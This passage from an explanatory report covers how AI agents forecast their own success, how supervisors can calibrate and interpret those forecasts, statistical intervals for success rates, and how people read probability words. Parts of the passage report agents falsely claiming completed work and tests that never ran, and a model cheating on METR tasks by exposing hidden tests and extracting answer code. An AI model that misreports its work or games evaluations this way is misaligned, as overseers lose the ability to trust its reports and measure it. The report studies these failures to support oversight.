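Every average in the table is far above the actual success rate. If we apply the truck's original payoffs to patches, with accepting a patch in place of sending the truck, an estimate of 73% implies an expected score of 0.46 points for each of GPT-5.2-Codex's patches. Accepting them all actually yields −0.30 per patch, worse than the −0.25 for declining them all. Large overestimates were also much more common than large underestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only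 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

The AUROCs are low, and with so few tasks they are imprecise. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude Opus 4.5, it runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. Most of these intervals include 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before a task was attempted than afterwards, even though they had less information. No single difference was statistically significant, so this might be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a tidy patch reassures the model reviewing it. On a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimate beforehand was 45%, because the exact name of an option in the underlying software was hard to know. After seeing a plausible patch, the reviewer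 raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

The agents' estimates of their own success fell as they worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Confidence declined over the run in 97% of its tasks and in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's. The decline was a poor sign of failure, because average confidence in the runs that later succeeded stayed within five points of the average in those that failed. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points against 38. A supervisor who recalled the agent whenever its estimate dropped below 25%, as the halfway rule for the truck recommends, would have stopped many runs that were about to succeed. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its estimates became better at separating successes from failures during the run, with AUROC rising from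 0.49 to 0.64.

Searching for bugs reduced the calibration error of the estimates from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In a task for an online library catalogue, a one-line patch that looked right also failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-seeking reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of its output, and gave it 25%. The bug-seeking review cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

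Consulting several models does not replace such scrutiny. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of these unanimous forecasts were correct.

### What recalibration can repair

A search for bugs could improve calibration simply by lowering the reviewer's estimates for all patches. This happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops on bad patches suggest that these two reviewers found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant.

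If a uniform reduction is all that's needed, arithmetic can supply it more cheaply. Platt scaling passes each stated estimate s through a curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where a and b are the values that best fit a record of past estimates and results. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, far below what the search for bugs achieved.

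But as long as a is positive, the curve keeps the patches in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The scaled estimates are right on average but give little information about any particular patch. Predicting 35% for every patch would give a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65² + 0.65 × 0.35², or about 0.23. The model's unscaled reviews scored 0.40, which is worse.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same pattern with token probabilities. For CodeLlama, an older model, recalibration cut the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. After recalibration, the skill score, which measures improvement over always forecasting the average success rate, was about 0.001.

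Recalibration is still worth doing, because a supervisor who learns that "73%" from this reviewer means roughly one chance in three will stop accepting patches unchecked. They still need a better signal to choose which patches to check first. The recalibration curve also depends on the past results used to fit it, so harder tasks or a new version of the model can make it inaccurate.

### Showing the model its own failures

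One can show a model its past results to see whether it corrects its own estimates, instead of adjusting them afterwards. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first took a baseline without showing models past results. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

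Barkan and colleagues then offered each model a series of nine paid contracts. Completing a task earned $1, failing lost $1 and declining cost nothing. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt.

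GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its AUROC had not improved, so it was no better at telling likely successes from likely failures, but it used that ability better by being more selective. All the models roughly followed the threshold rule given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so their choices fell short of the best possible. Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50% even after repeated failures.

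In a third experiment, ten models worked through tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave a new estimate after every action. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed and slowly in runs that would fail, so their discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

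This is the opposite of the decline that Kaddour and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.5. Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues questioned a second instance observing it. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause is uncertain. A supervisor could not have relied on the direction of change in either case.

A larger record of past cases may help more than nine contracts. The method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* retrieves similar past cases and bases its estimate on how they turned out. On AppWorld, a benchmark where failed runs tend to show no obvious errors, its average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.72 for asking the model directly. Cao and colleagues' robots used a similar approach when they searched their practice runs for similar moments. Both methods need someone to collect the cases first.

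### Newer models

The models in these two studies are no longer the strongest, and calibration has improved since. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model rated its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, and the Claude models did especially well. Discrimination had generally improved on a set of customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files. Some of the newest models had worse discrimination on GAIA than older ones.

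Some of the apparent overconfidence in such tests comes from faulty tasks. Of the 50 original customer-service tasks, 24 had problems such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Calibration scores improved when Rabanser and colleagues left those 24 tasks out.

Agents' forecasts are still too optimistic when made before starting a task. Suvarna and colleagues asked GLM-5.2 to estimate its chance of success from the task description alone. Its average forecast was 13 percentage points too high on one set of command-line tasks and 15 points too high on a harder set. Two small models' forecasts were 22 to 41 points too high. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A supervisor therefore needs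 to know each agent's record to interpret its forecasts.

### Training confidence on the final result

Rather than adjusting a model's estimates or its prompt, Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, changed the model. With each action the agent writes a number for the chance that the whole task will eventually succeed. During training it attempts the same task six times, and the result of each attempt (Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure) becomes the label for every step in it. A step with stated confidence c then earns a reward of

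1 − (c − Y)².

This is one minus the Brier score, and stating the true chance of success maximises it on average. If the true chance is 20%, stating 0.2 gives an average of 1 − (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.84, while stating 0.9 gives 0.35. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group and reinforces both success at the task and accurate confidence.

Hathidara used a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, and three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household chores described in text), TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (an online shop). The first training runs used recorded attempts. AUROC over all steps rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop.

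Those gains look less impressive beside a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output. It reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a high step number suggests failure, but only after most of the work is done.

Hathidara therefore looked separately at the first three steps, where the step number does not predict success. After live training in ALFWorld with four versions of the reward, AUROC over those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent still completed roughly one in five tasks.

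Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but most of that improvement, as with Platt scaling, came from lowering average confidence toward the actual success rate. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that simply gave low estimates at every step would show a similar improvement.

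Training mainly improved the agent's ability to recognise which tasks were too hard, and this gain was present from the first step. It didn't measurably improve the agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same ALFWorld task. In TextWorld, it improved that ability over the first three steps but not over the full episode. Confidence trained in this way would help a supervisor more in deciding whether to assign a task than in deciding when to interrupt it. The live results in WebShop were inconclusive, and a model twice the size showed a smaller gain in ALFWorld. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for the large commercial models that people usually supervise.

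### The agent's own account of finished work

When a coding agent stops, the supervisor usually sees a written summary with no probability of success. An agent that reports "done" is in effect forecasting a 100% chance of success, just when the supervisor must decide whether to check the work.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' summaries of their work with automatic logs of their actions, using 5,851 sessions recorded by developers in their own projects. On average, a summary mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median summary made four claims. But a language model given only the summary could reconstruct little of the log, scoring about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Summaries left out almost as much when the work went well as when a developer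 later had to change the code. When an agent departed from its original plan, its summary tended to resemble the plan more than the actions it took.

A third of the claims in these summaries were about outcomes, such as a fixed bug or a successful test. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a sample by hand, they found reported outcomes that no action supported. One agent reported that all tests passed, though it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported sending its changes to the shared repository, and a third reported opening a request for review, but neither action was in the log.

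It is harder to say how often this happens. A language model judged 35.3% of all claims unsupported, but it agreed with the human coder on only 56% of a sample of 99, and its errors usually favoured the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat the figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated success. The largest group described unfinished work as complete. Another 56 claims treated a partial check as proof of a broader claim. For example, one agent assured its user that a program would start normally after a test that had not used the program's actual services.

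Developers now check their newest models for false claims of success. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores false claims of completion in the safety documents for its Claude 5 models, and acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

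A supervisor can check many of the claims in a summary against the log, but can't check a probability this way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that the display link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and mark any outcome for which the log contains no such action. For example, the display would mark "all tests pass" if the log contained no test run.

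## How to put an interval around a success rate or a forecast

A supervisor can check a stated probability only against a record of results, and the record is often short. For example, a delivery truck that must arrive within 75 minutes might have done so on 18 of its 20 missions. Its observed success rate is 90%, but a truck with a long-run rate of 80% would do at least that well in about one of every five sets of 20 missions. An interval indicates how far the observed 90% could be from the truck's long-run rate. Statisticians use several kinds of interval for different questions.

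| Range | Question it answers | 95% range for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | Which long-run success rates fit the record? | 70% to 97% |
| Bayesian credible interval | Where does the long-run rate probably lie, given the record and an assumption made beforehand? | 70% to 97% |
| Prediction interval | What will happen on the next missions? | 6 to 10 successes in the next ten |
| Conformal prediction set | What could happen on this mission, judging by past forecasting errors? | Travel time of 41 to 79 minutes |

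### The long-run success rate

The 95% in a confidence interval describes the procedure. If many supervisors each recorded 20 missions and applied the same procedure, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. No supervisor could tell whether their own interval was one of those that missed it.

The usual textbook formula takes the observed rate, p̂, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

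p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 18 successes in 20 missions, this formula gives 77% to 103%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. The formula is wrong because it calculates the standard error as if the true rate were exactly 90%. A truck with a true rate of 70% would have more variable results, so 18 successes out of 20 from such a truck would be less surprising than the formula implies.

The Wilson interval corrects this by testing each possible rate p with its own standard error. It keeps every p for which the gap between p̂ and p is at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends:

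[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For the truck, the interval runs from 69.9% to 97.2%. It extends 20 points below the observed rate of 90% but only 7 above it. With ten times as many missions and the same success rate, 180 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

A Bayesian credible interval starts from a prior, an assumption about how plausible each success rate was before the first mission. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The calculation then weights each rate p by p¹⁸(1 − p)², its relative chance of producing the recorded 18 successes and 2 failures. The middle 95% of the resulting distribution again runs from about 70% to 97%. A supervisor who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of being in this range. Someone who knew that similar trucks usually fail half their missions would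 start from a different prior and get a lower range.

### The next missions

Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next mission succeeds is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 86.4%. This is below the observed rate of 90% because the prior pulls an estimate based on a short record towards 50%.

The chance of ten successes in a row is about 30%. If the next mission succeeds, the record becomes 19 out of 21 and the chance of another success rises to 20/23. After nine successes, that chance is 28/31. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.296. A supervisor who took 90% as exact would calculate 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Taking 86.4% as exact would give only 23%, which is too low because the ten missions share one unknown success rate, so a truck that is better than its record suggests is better on all ten. The same calculation gives a 98% chance of at least six successes and a 93% chance of at least seven, so a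 95% prediction interval has to start at six.

Travel times make it easier to see the difference between an interval for the average and an interval for the next result. Suppose the 20 missions took 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes and a bell-shaped spread. With so few missions, the multiplier is 2.09 instead of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval for the average is 60 ± 2.09 × 10/√20, or about 55 to 65 minutes. The 95% prediction interval for the next mission is 60 ± 2.09 × 10 × √(1 + 1/20), or about 39 to 81 minutes. Only the confidence interval is entirely below the 75-minute limit, so a supervisor who mistook it for the prediction interval would think a late arrival almost impossible.

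*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) distinguishes uncertainty about an average from variation in individual outcomes, and points out that more data reduce only the first. After 2,000 trips, the truck's average trip time would be known to within half a minute, but the next trip could still take 20 minutes more or less than the average. The confidence interval suits a manager comparing two routes over a year, and the prediction interval suits a supervisor deciding about this afternoon's delivery.

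Reports often don't say which of these a range describes. Hofman and colleagues cite a count of the error bars in articles published in the journal *Nature Methods* in 2012. Of those bars, 49% showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% came with no explanation. For the truck, an error bar would extend 2.2 minutes each way if it showed one standard error and 10 minutes if it showed one standard deviation.

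### Conformal prediction

The travel-time intervals above depend on the spread being bell-shaped. Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the shape, and it works with any forecasting method, including a planner's simulation or a language model's estimate. The steps for the truck are as follows.

1. Choose a forecasting method and keep it fixed. Here it is the planner's predicted travel time.
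2. Take past missions that played no part in building the method, and note how many minutes each forecast was off. Here there are 20.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, multiply 0.9 by the number of missions plus one, which gives 18.9, and round up to 19. The 19th-smallest error, say 12 minutes, becomes the margin.
4. Add the margin to the new forecast and subtract it. A forecast of 60 minutes becomes a range of 48 to 72.

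A range made this way has at least a 90% chance of containing the actual travel time if the missions are exchangeable, meaning that the 20 past missions and the new one could equally well have come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 21, so it has a 19/21 chance, or 90.5%, of being among the 19 smallest. For 95% coverage, the margin is the largest of the 20 past errors. If that is 19 minutes, the range is 41 to 79 minutes. For 99% coverage, the margin would have to be the 21st smallest past error, which doesn't exist, so the only valid range is unlimited. A finite 99% range requires at least 99 past missions.

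The same steps work when the result is a category. The error is then one minus the forecast probability of the actual result. If the 19th-smallest error is 0.80, the prediction set contains every result with a forecast probability of at least 20%. For a delivery with a 50% chance of arriving on time, 30% of arriving late, 15% of returning undelivered and 5% of being lost, the set is "on time or late".

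The 90% guarantee is an average over all missions, so it may not hold for each type of mission. If four missions in five are on flat roads and the rest are in the mountains, the ranges could be right 97% of the time on flat roads and only 62% of the time in the mountains. The guarantee is also an average over the past records that could have been collected. With only 20 errors in each record, about one record in twenty would produce ranges that cover less than 78% of later missions.

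Exchangeability fails if winter arrives, engineers update the planner, or the supervisor starts sending the truck on harder jobs. The method can correct for a planner that has always been wrong in the same way, because it uses errors measured on the road, but not for one that has recently become worse.

### A record without failures

Twenty successes in 20 missions do not show that the truck never fails. To find the highest failure rate q that still fits the record, we can ask when a perfect run would become too lucky to believe:

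(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05.

The solution is q = 13.9%. At any higher failure rate, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This is a one-sided 95% bound, which uses the whole 5% allowance for the upper limit because the concern is that the truck fails too often. The approximation 3/n gives 15% here.

The bound falls slowly, and the truck must complete 299 missions without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%. The safety standards that Rabanser and colleagues list include an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone can't establish that rate, because it would take about three billion flight hours without such an error. Rabanser and colleagues also describe how the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

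### When the width matters

For a single decision with fixed payoffs, the mean probability determines the best choice. When a failure loses 10 points, the truck should be sent only if its chance of success is above 88.6%. At 86.4%, sending it loses an average of 0.5 points, twice as much as declining, so it should stay in the depot. A second truck, with 1,900 successes in 2,200 missions, has a much narrower interval, from 85% to 88%, but it should also stay in the depot because its chance of success is almost the same.

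How the supervisor calculates the mean can matter more than the interval's width. If they used the observed 90% as the mean, sending would lose 0.1 points on average and would be the better choice. When the mean is near the decision threshold and the record is short, the choice of prior can determine the decision.

The interval's width becomes important when the supervisor can run more tests. Suppose ten trials are possible on a closed course that resembles the real roads, with a hundred deliveries to follow. If the first truck succeeds in all ten, its estimated chance of success rises to 29/32, or 90.6%, and sending it becomes the better choice by 0.22 points per delivery. Nine successes would leave the estimate at 87.5%, still below the threshold. The truck has a 30% chance of succeeding in all ten, so the trials would add about 6.5 points on average over the hundred deliveries, and the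 supervisor should run them if doing so would lose fewer points than that. Trials would add nothing for the second truck, because ten more successes would hardly change its estimate.

A wide interval is also a reason to limit how much is risked at once. Over a hundred deliveries, both trucks should fail about 14 times on average. The standard deviation is about 3.5 failures for the well-tested truck and 8 for the less-tested truck, because an error in the estimated rate affects every delivery. There is about a 7% chance that the less-tested truck's true success rate is below 75%. A company that could absorb 15 failures but not 30 might send the less-tested truck on only a few deliveries at a time.

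The results of those first deliveries deserve close attention because two failures in a row would lower the less-tested truck's estimate from 86% to 79%, enough to change some decisions. The same failures would barely change the other truck's estimate, and its supervisor could reasonably treat them as bad luck unless something on the road had changed.

### An interval at the edge of its data

All these calculations measure only the error from seeing a limited number of cases. Other errors can be larger in practice, as estimates from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. For each AI agent, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to this time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time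 on tasks that take an expert two hours. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can run unattended.

To locate the crossing point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so there were few failures to set an upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with that set of tasks.

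The intervals have some value despite their width. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals. This is some evidence that the intervals account for sampling error, although the two sets of tasks were similar in kind.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks can make it possible to estimate the interval's upper limit again, but people have to judge success on open-ended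 ones.

### Failures that come together

The Wilson formula treats the 20 missions as independent. If the truck drove four routes five times each, and one route has a bridge too low for it, the failures will come together and the record contains less information than its length suggests. For groups of m runs, a common correction replaces the number of runs, n, with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With ρ at 0.5, the 20 missions count as fewer than seven, and the interval widens to between 52% and 99%.

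This dependence can be strong. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, ρ is about 0.67, so six runs of one task give about as much information on the average success rate as 1.4 runs of separate tasks. Analysts can allow for this by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs when they calculate an interval.

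Dependence can help a supervisor who knows which tasks fail. An agent that always fails the same two tasks out of 20 and passes the other 18 has the same average success rate as one that fails each task 10% of the time, but the supervisor can avoid giving the first agent those two tasks. Rabanser and colleagues measure this predictability by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on repeated runs of a task. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.64.

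### Changed conditions

If all 20 of the truck's missions took place in dry weather, the interval of 70% to 97% applies only to dry weather. If a fifth of next month's missions take place in snow and the truck succeeds on 90% of the dry ones, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, depending on how it performs in snow. More missions in dry weather would not narrow that range. Rabanser and colleagues propose repeating an agent's tests with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and rearranged data, then dividing the new success rate by the original one. This measures the effect of only those changes the tester thought of.

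The change from tests to real work may be much larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary by Naam, compares projected time horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he puts the length of real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Projections based on METR's measurements and a general capability index were 41 and 33 times as long.

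Part of that gap comes from the units, because METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project. Naam acknowledges that a specialist might need only a tenth of the time. He also adjusted OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Even after a tenfold allowance, the projections are still three or four times too long, a larger error than many sampling intervals would suggest. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

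### What counts as a success

An interval also depends on which outcomes are counted as successes, and the calculation can't show whether that count is right. If two of the truck's 18 on-time deliveries arrived with damaged goods and the customer counts those as failures, the record is 16 out of 20 and the Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%.

METR (2026) faced a far larger version of this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, for example by submitting code that exposed a task's hidden tests or by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

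| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The interval in the first row ends at 40 hours, far below the estimate in the last row, because it includes only sampling error under one scoring rule. Leaving the attempts out is not neutral either, since it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

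Less visible choices in the analysis also change the estimates. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

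The human times are uncertain too. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widened the intervals by 14%. A consistent error in the times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An AI wrote most of the analysis code, so the figures need independent checking, but they illustrate how a consistent error could shift the whole interval a long way even when including the uncertainty widens it only modestly.

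A separate interval for each scoring rule is more useful to a supervisor than one wider interval that blends them. For the truck, the intervals are 70% to 97% for arriving on time and 58% to 92% for arriving on time with the goods intact. The supervisor can then use the one that matches the delivery.

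## How people read a single probability in numbers, words and pictures

A bare percentage such as "80% likely to succeed" doesn't show its reference class, the set of cases it refers to, so a supervisor must work out what the 80% is a share of. For a truck carrying 100 parcels, it could mean that eight in ten trips like this one deliver everything and the other two deliver nothing, or that about 80 of the parcels will arrive. Both readings give an average of 80 parcels, but a customer who needs at least 50 can rely on getting them only if the figure is a share of parcels.

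### Eighty per cent of what?

Weather forecasts have the same gap. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that rain falls on three out of ten days that follow weather like today's. The survey offered this reading and two wrong ones: that it will rain 30% of the time, or in 30% of the region.

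About two thirds of the New Yorkers chose the correct reading. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan only a fifth to a third did, and the most common choice was "30% of the time". When asked which reading was the least appropriate, people in all four European cities picked the correct one most often. Some people gave their own explanations, such as that three out of ten meteorologists expect rain. Long exposure to such forecasts helped only slightly. According to the journalist Begley, a study of 450 American college students led by the psychologist Susan Joslyn found that only about half knew the correct meaning.

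How many people misread a chance of rain depends partly on how researchers ask. In a 1980 survey of 79 people in Oregon, only 3% chose the "time" reading and 3% the "area" reading. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the other options in that survey may have attracted people because they were longer and more explicit. Misreading the forecast also doesn't necessarily change what people do. On average, people who understood it correctly said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, and those who read it as a share of the region said 51%.

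A misreading matters more when it turns an all-or-nothing risk into a partial loss, or the reverse. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought they would have problems in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When he said instead that three to five out of every ten patients have such problems, they seemed more at ease. This is one doctor's experience, not an experiment, but he hadn't noticed the misunderstanding while using the old wording.

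Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always naming the reference class. For an autonomous system, that class could be simulated runs ("In 8 of 10 simulated runs of this plan, the truck arrived by 15:00") or real trips ("Of past trips that the system rated at about 80%, 8 in 10 arrived by 15:00"). The two figures can differ widely if the planner's model is wrong, and only the record of past trips can show whether the system is calibrated.

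### Words for probabilities

Many organisations report probabilities in words, partly because exact figures can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses seven phrases with fixed meanings, from "exceptionally unlikely" (below 1%) to "virtually certain" (above 99%).

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers understand the IPCC's probability phrases as intended. They gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open a table of the official meanings, and others saw a numerical range printed beside each phrase.

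| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading without a printed range | Median reading with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a printed range, readers gave the extreme phrases probabilities closer to 50% than the official meanings, and the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same number. Individuals also differed widely, and a quarter took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the ranges reduced the share of best estimates outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%, which is still large given that readers could see the correct range. The wording of the sentences may explain part of this. To balance the phrases, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, and three became double negatives, such as one stating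 that it is very unlikely that heat waves will not become more frequent.

Differences of this size can change a supervisor's decision. When a failed trip loses 10 points, the truck should go if its chance of success exceeds 88.6%. Suppose the system describes a trip as "very likely" to succeed, a phrase it uses for chances above 90%. The truck should go, but a supervisor who takes the phrase to mean 86% will keep it in the depot.

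Readers in other countries show the same pattern. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), the test drew almost 11,000 responses, and readers in every sample placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most readers put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University. Translation can add to the variation. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers departed further from the official meanings than British readers did, and disagreed more among themselves.

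Where the numbers appear makes a large difference. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports, which follow a different standard. That standard gives each phrase its own range, with no overlaps. "Likely", for example, means 55–80%. Participants stated the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writer meant. The researchers calculated the overlap by dividing the part shared with the official range by the total span of the two ranges. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%.

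| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| In brackets beside the phrase | 66% | 82% |
| In a pop-up when the cursor is over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |

Fewer than half the participants opened the table, and those who did opened it for two of the eight sentences on average. A similar share, 46%, reported using the pop-up, though they used it for more of the sentences. Even among people who used these aids, the average overlap was below 50%.

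Designers can also choose probability ranges that suit ordinary usage. Budescu and others derived new ranges for the climate phrases from what Americans said the phrases meant, then checked these against the answers of Australian and British readers. About 40% of the answers agreed with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. This makes the phrases easier to understand but leaves fewer of them for very rare or nearly certain events, because people seldom give everyday phrases such extreme meanings.

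In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, readers disagreed more about the negative phrases "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about their positive counterparts. Wintle and colleagues also cite a study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping as one whose effect was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had assigned both phrases the same probability. A supervisor could therefore give a robot permission more often when it reports "some chance of getting through" than when it reports "doubtful", even if the forecasts are identical.

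Robot labels such as "fair" and "good" have the same problems, and they describe a score rather than a probability. A designer who keeps the labels could print the probability and the event beside them, as in "good, 78% chance of arriving by 15:00". Organisations sometimes resist using numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose staff at first feared that numbers would make their judgements look like scientific measurements. The staff got used to the numbers, which drew more attention to their estimates.

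### What readers infer from a language model's prose

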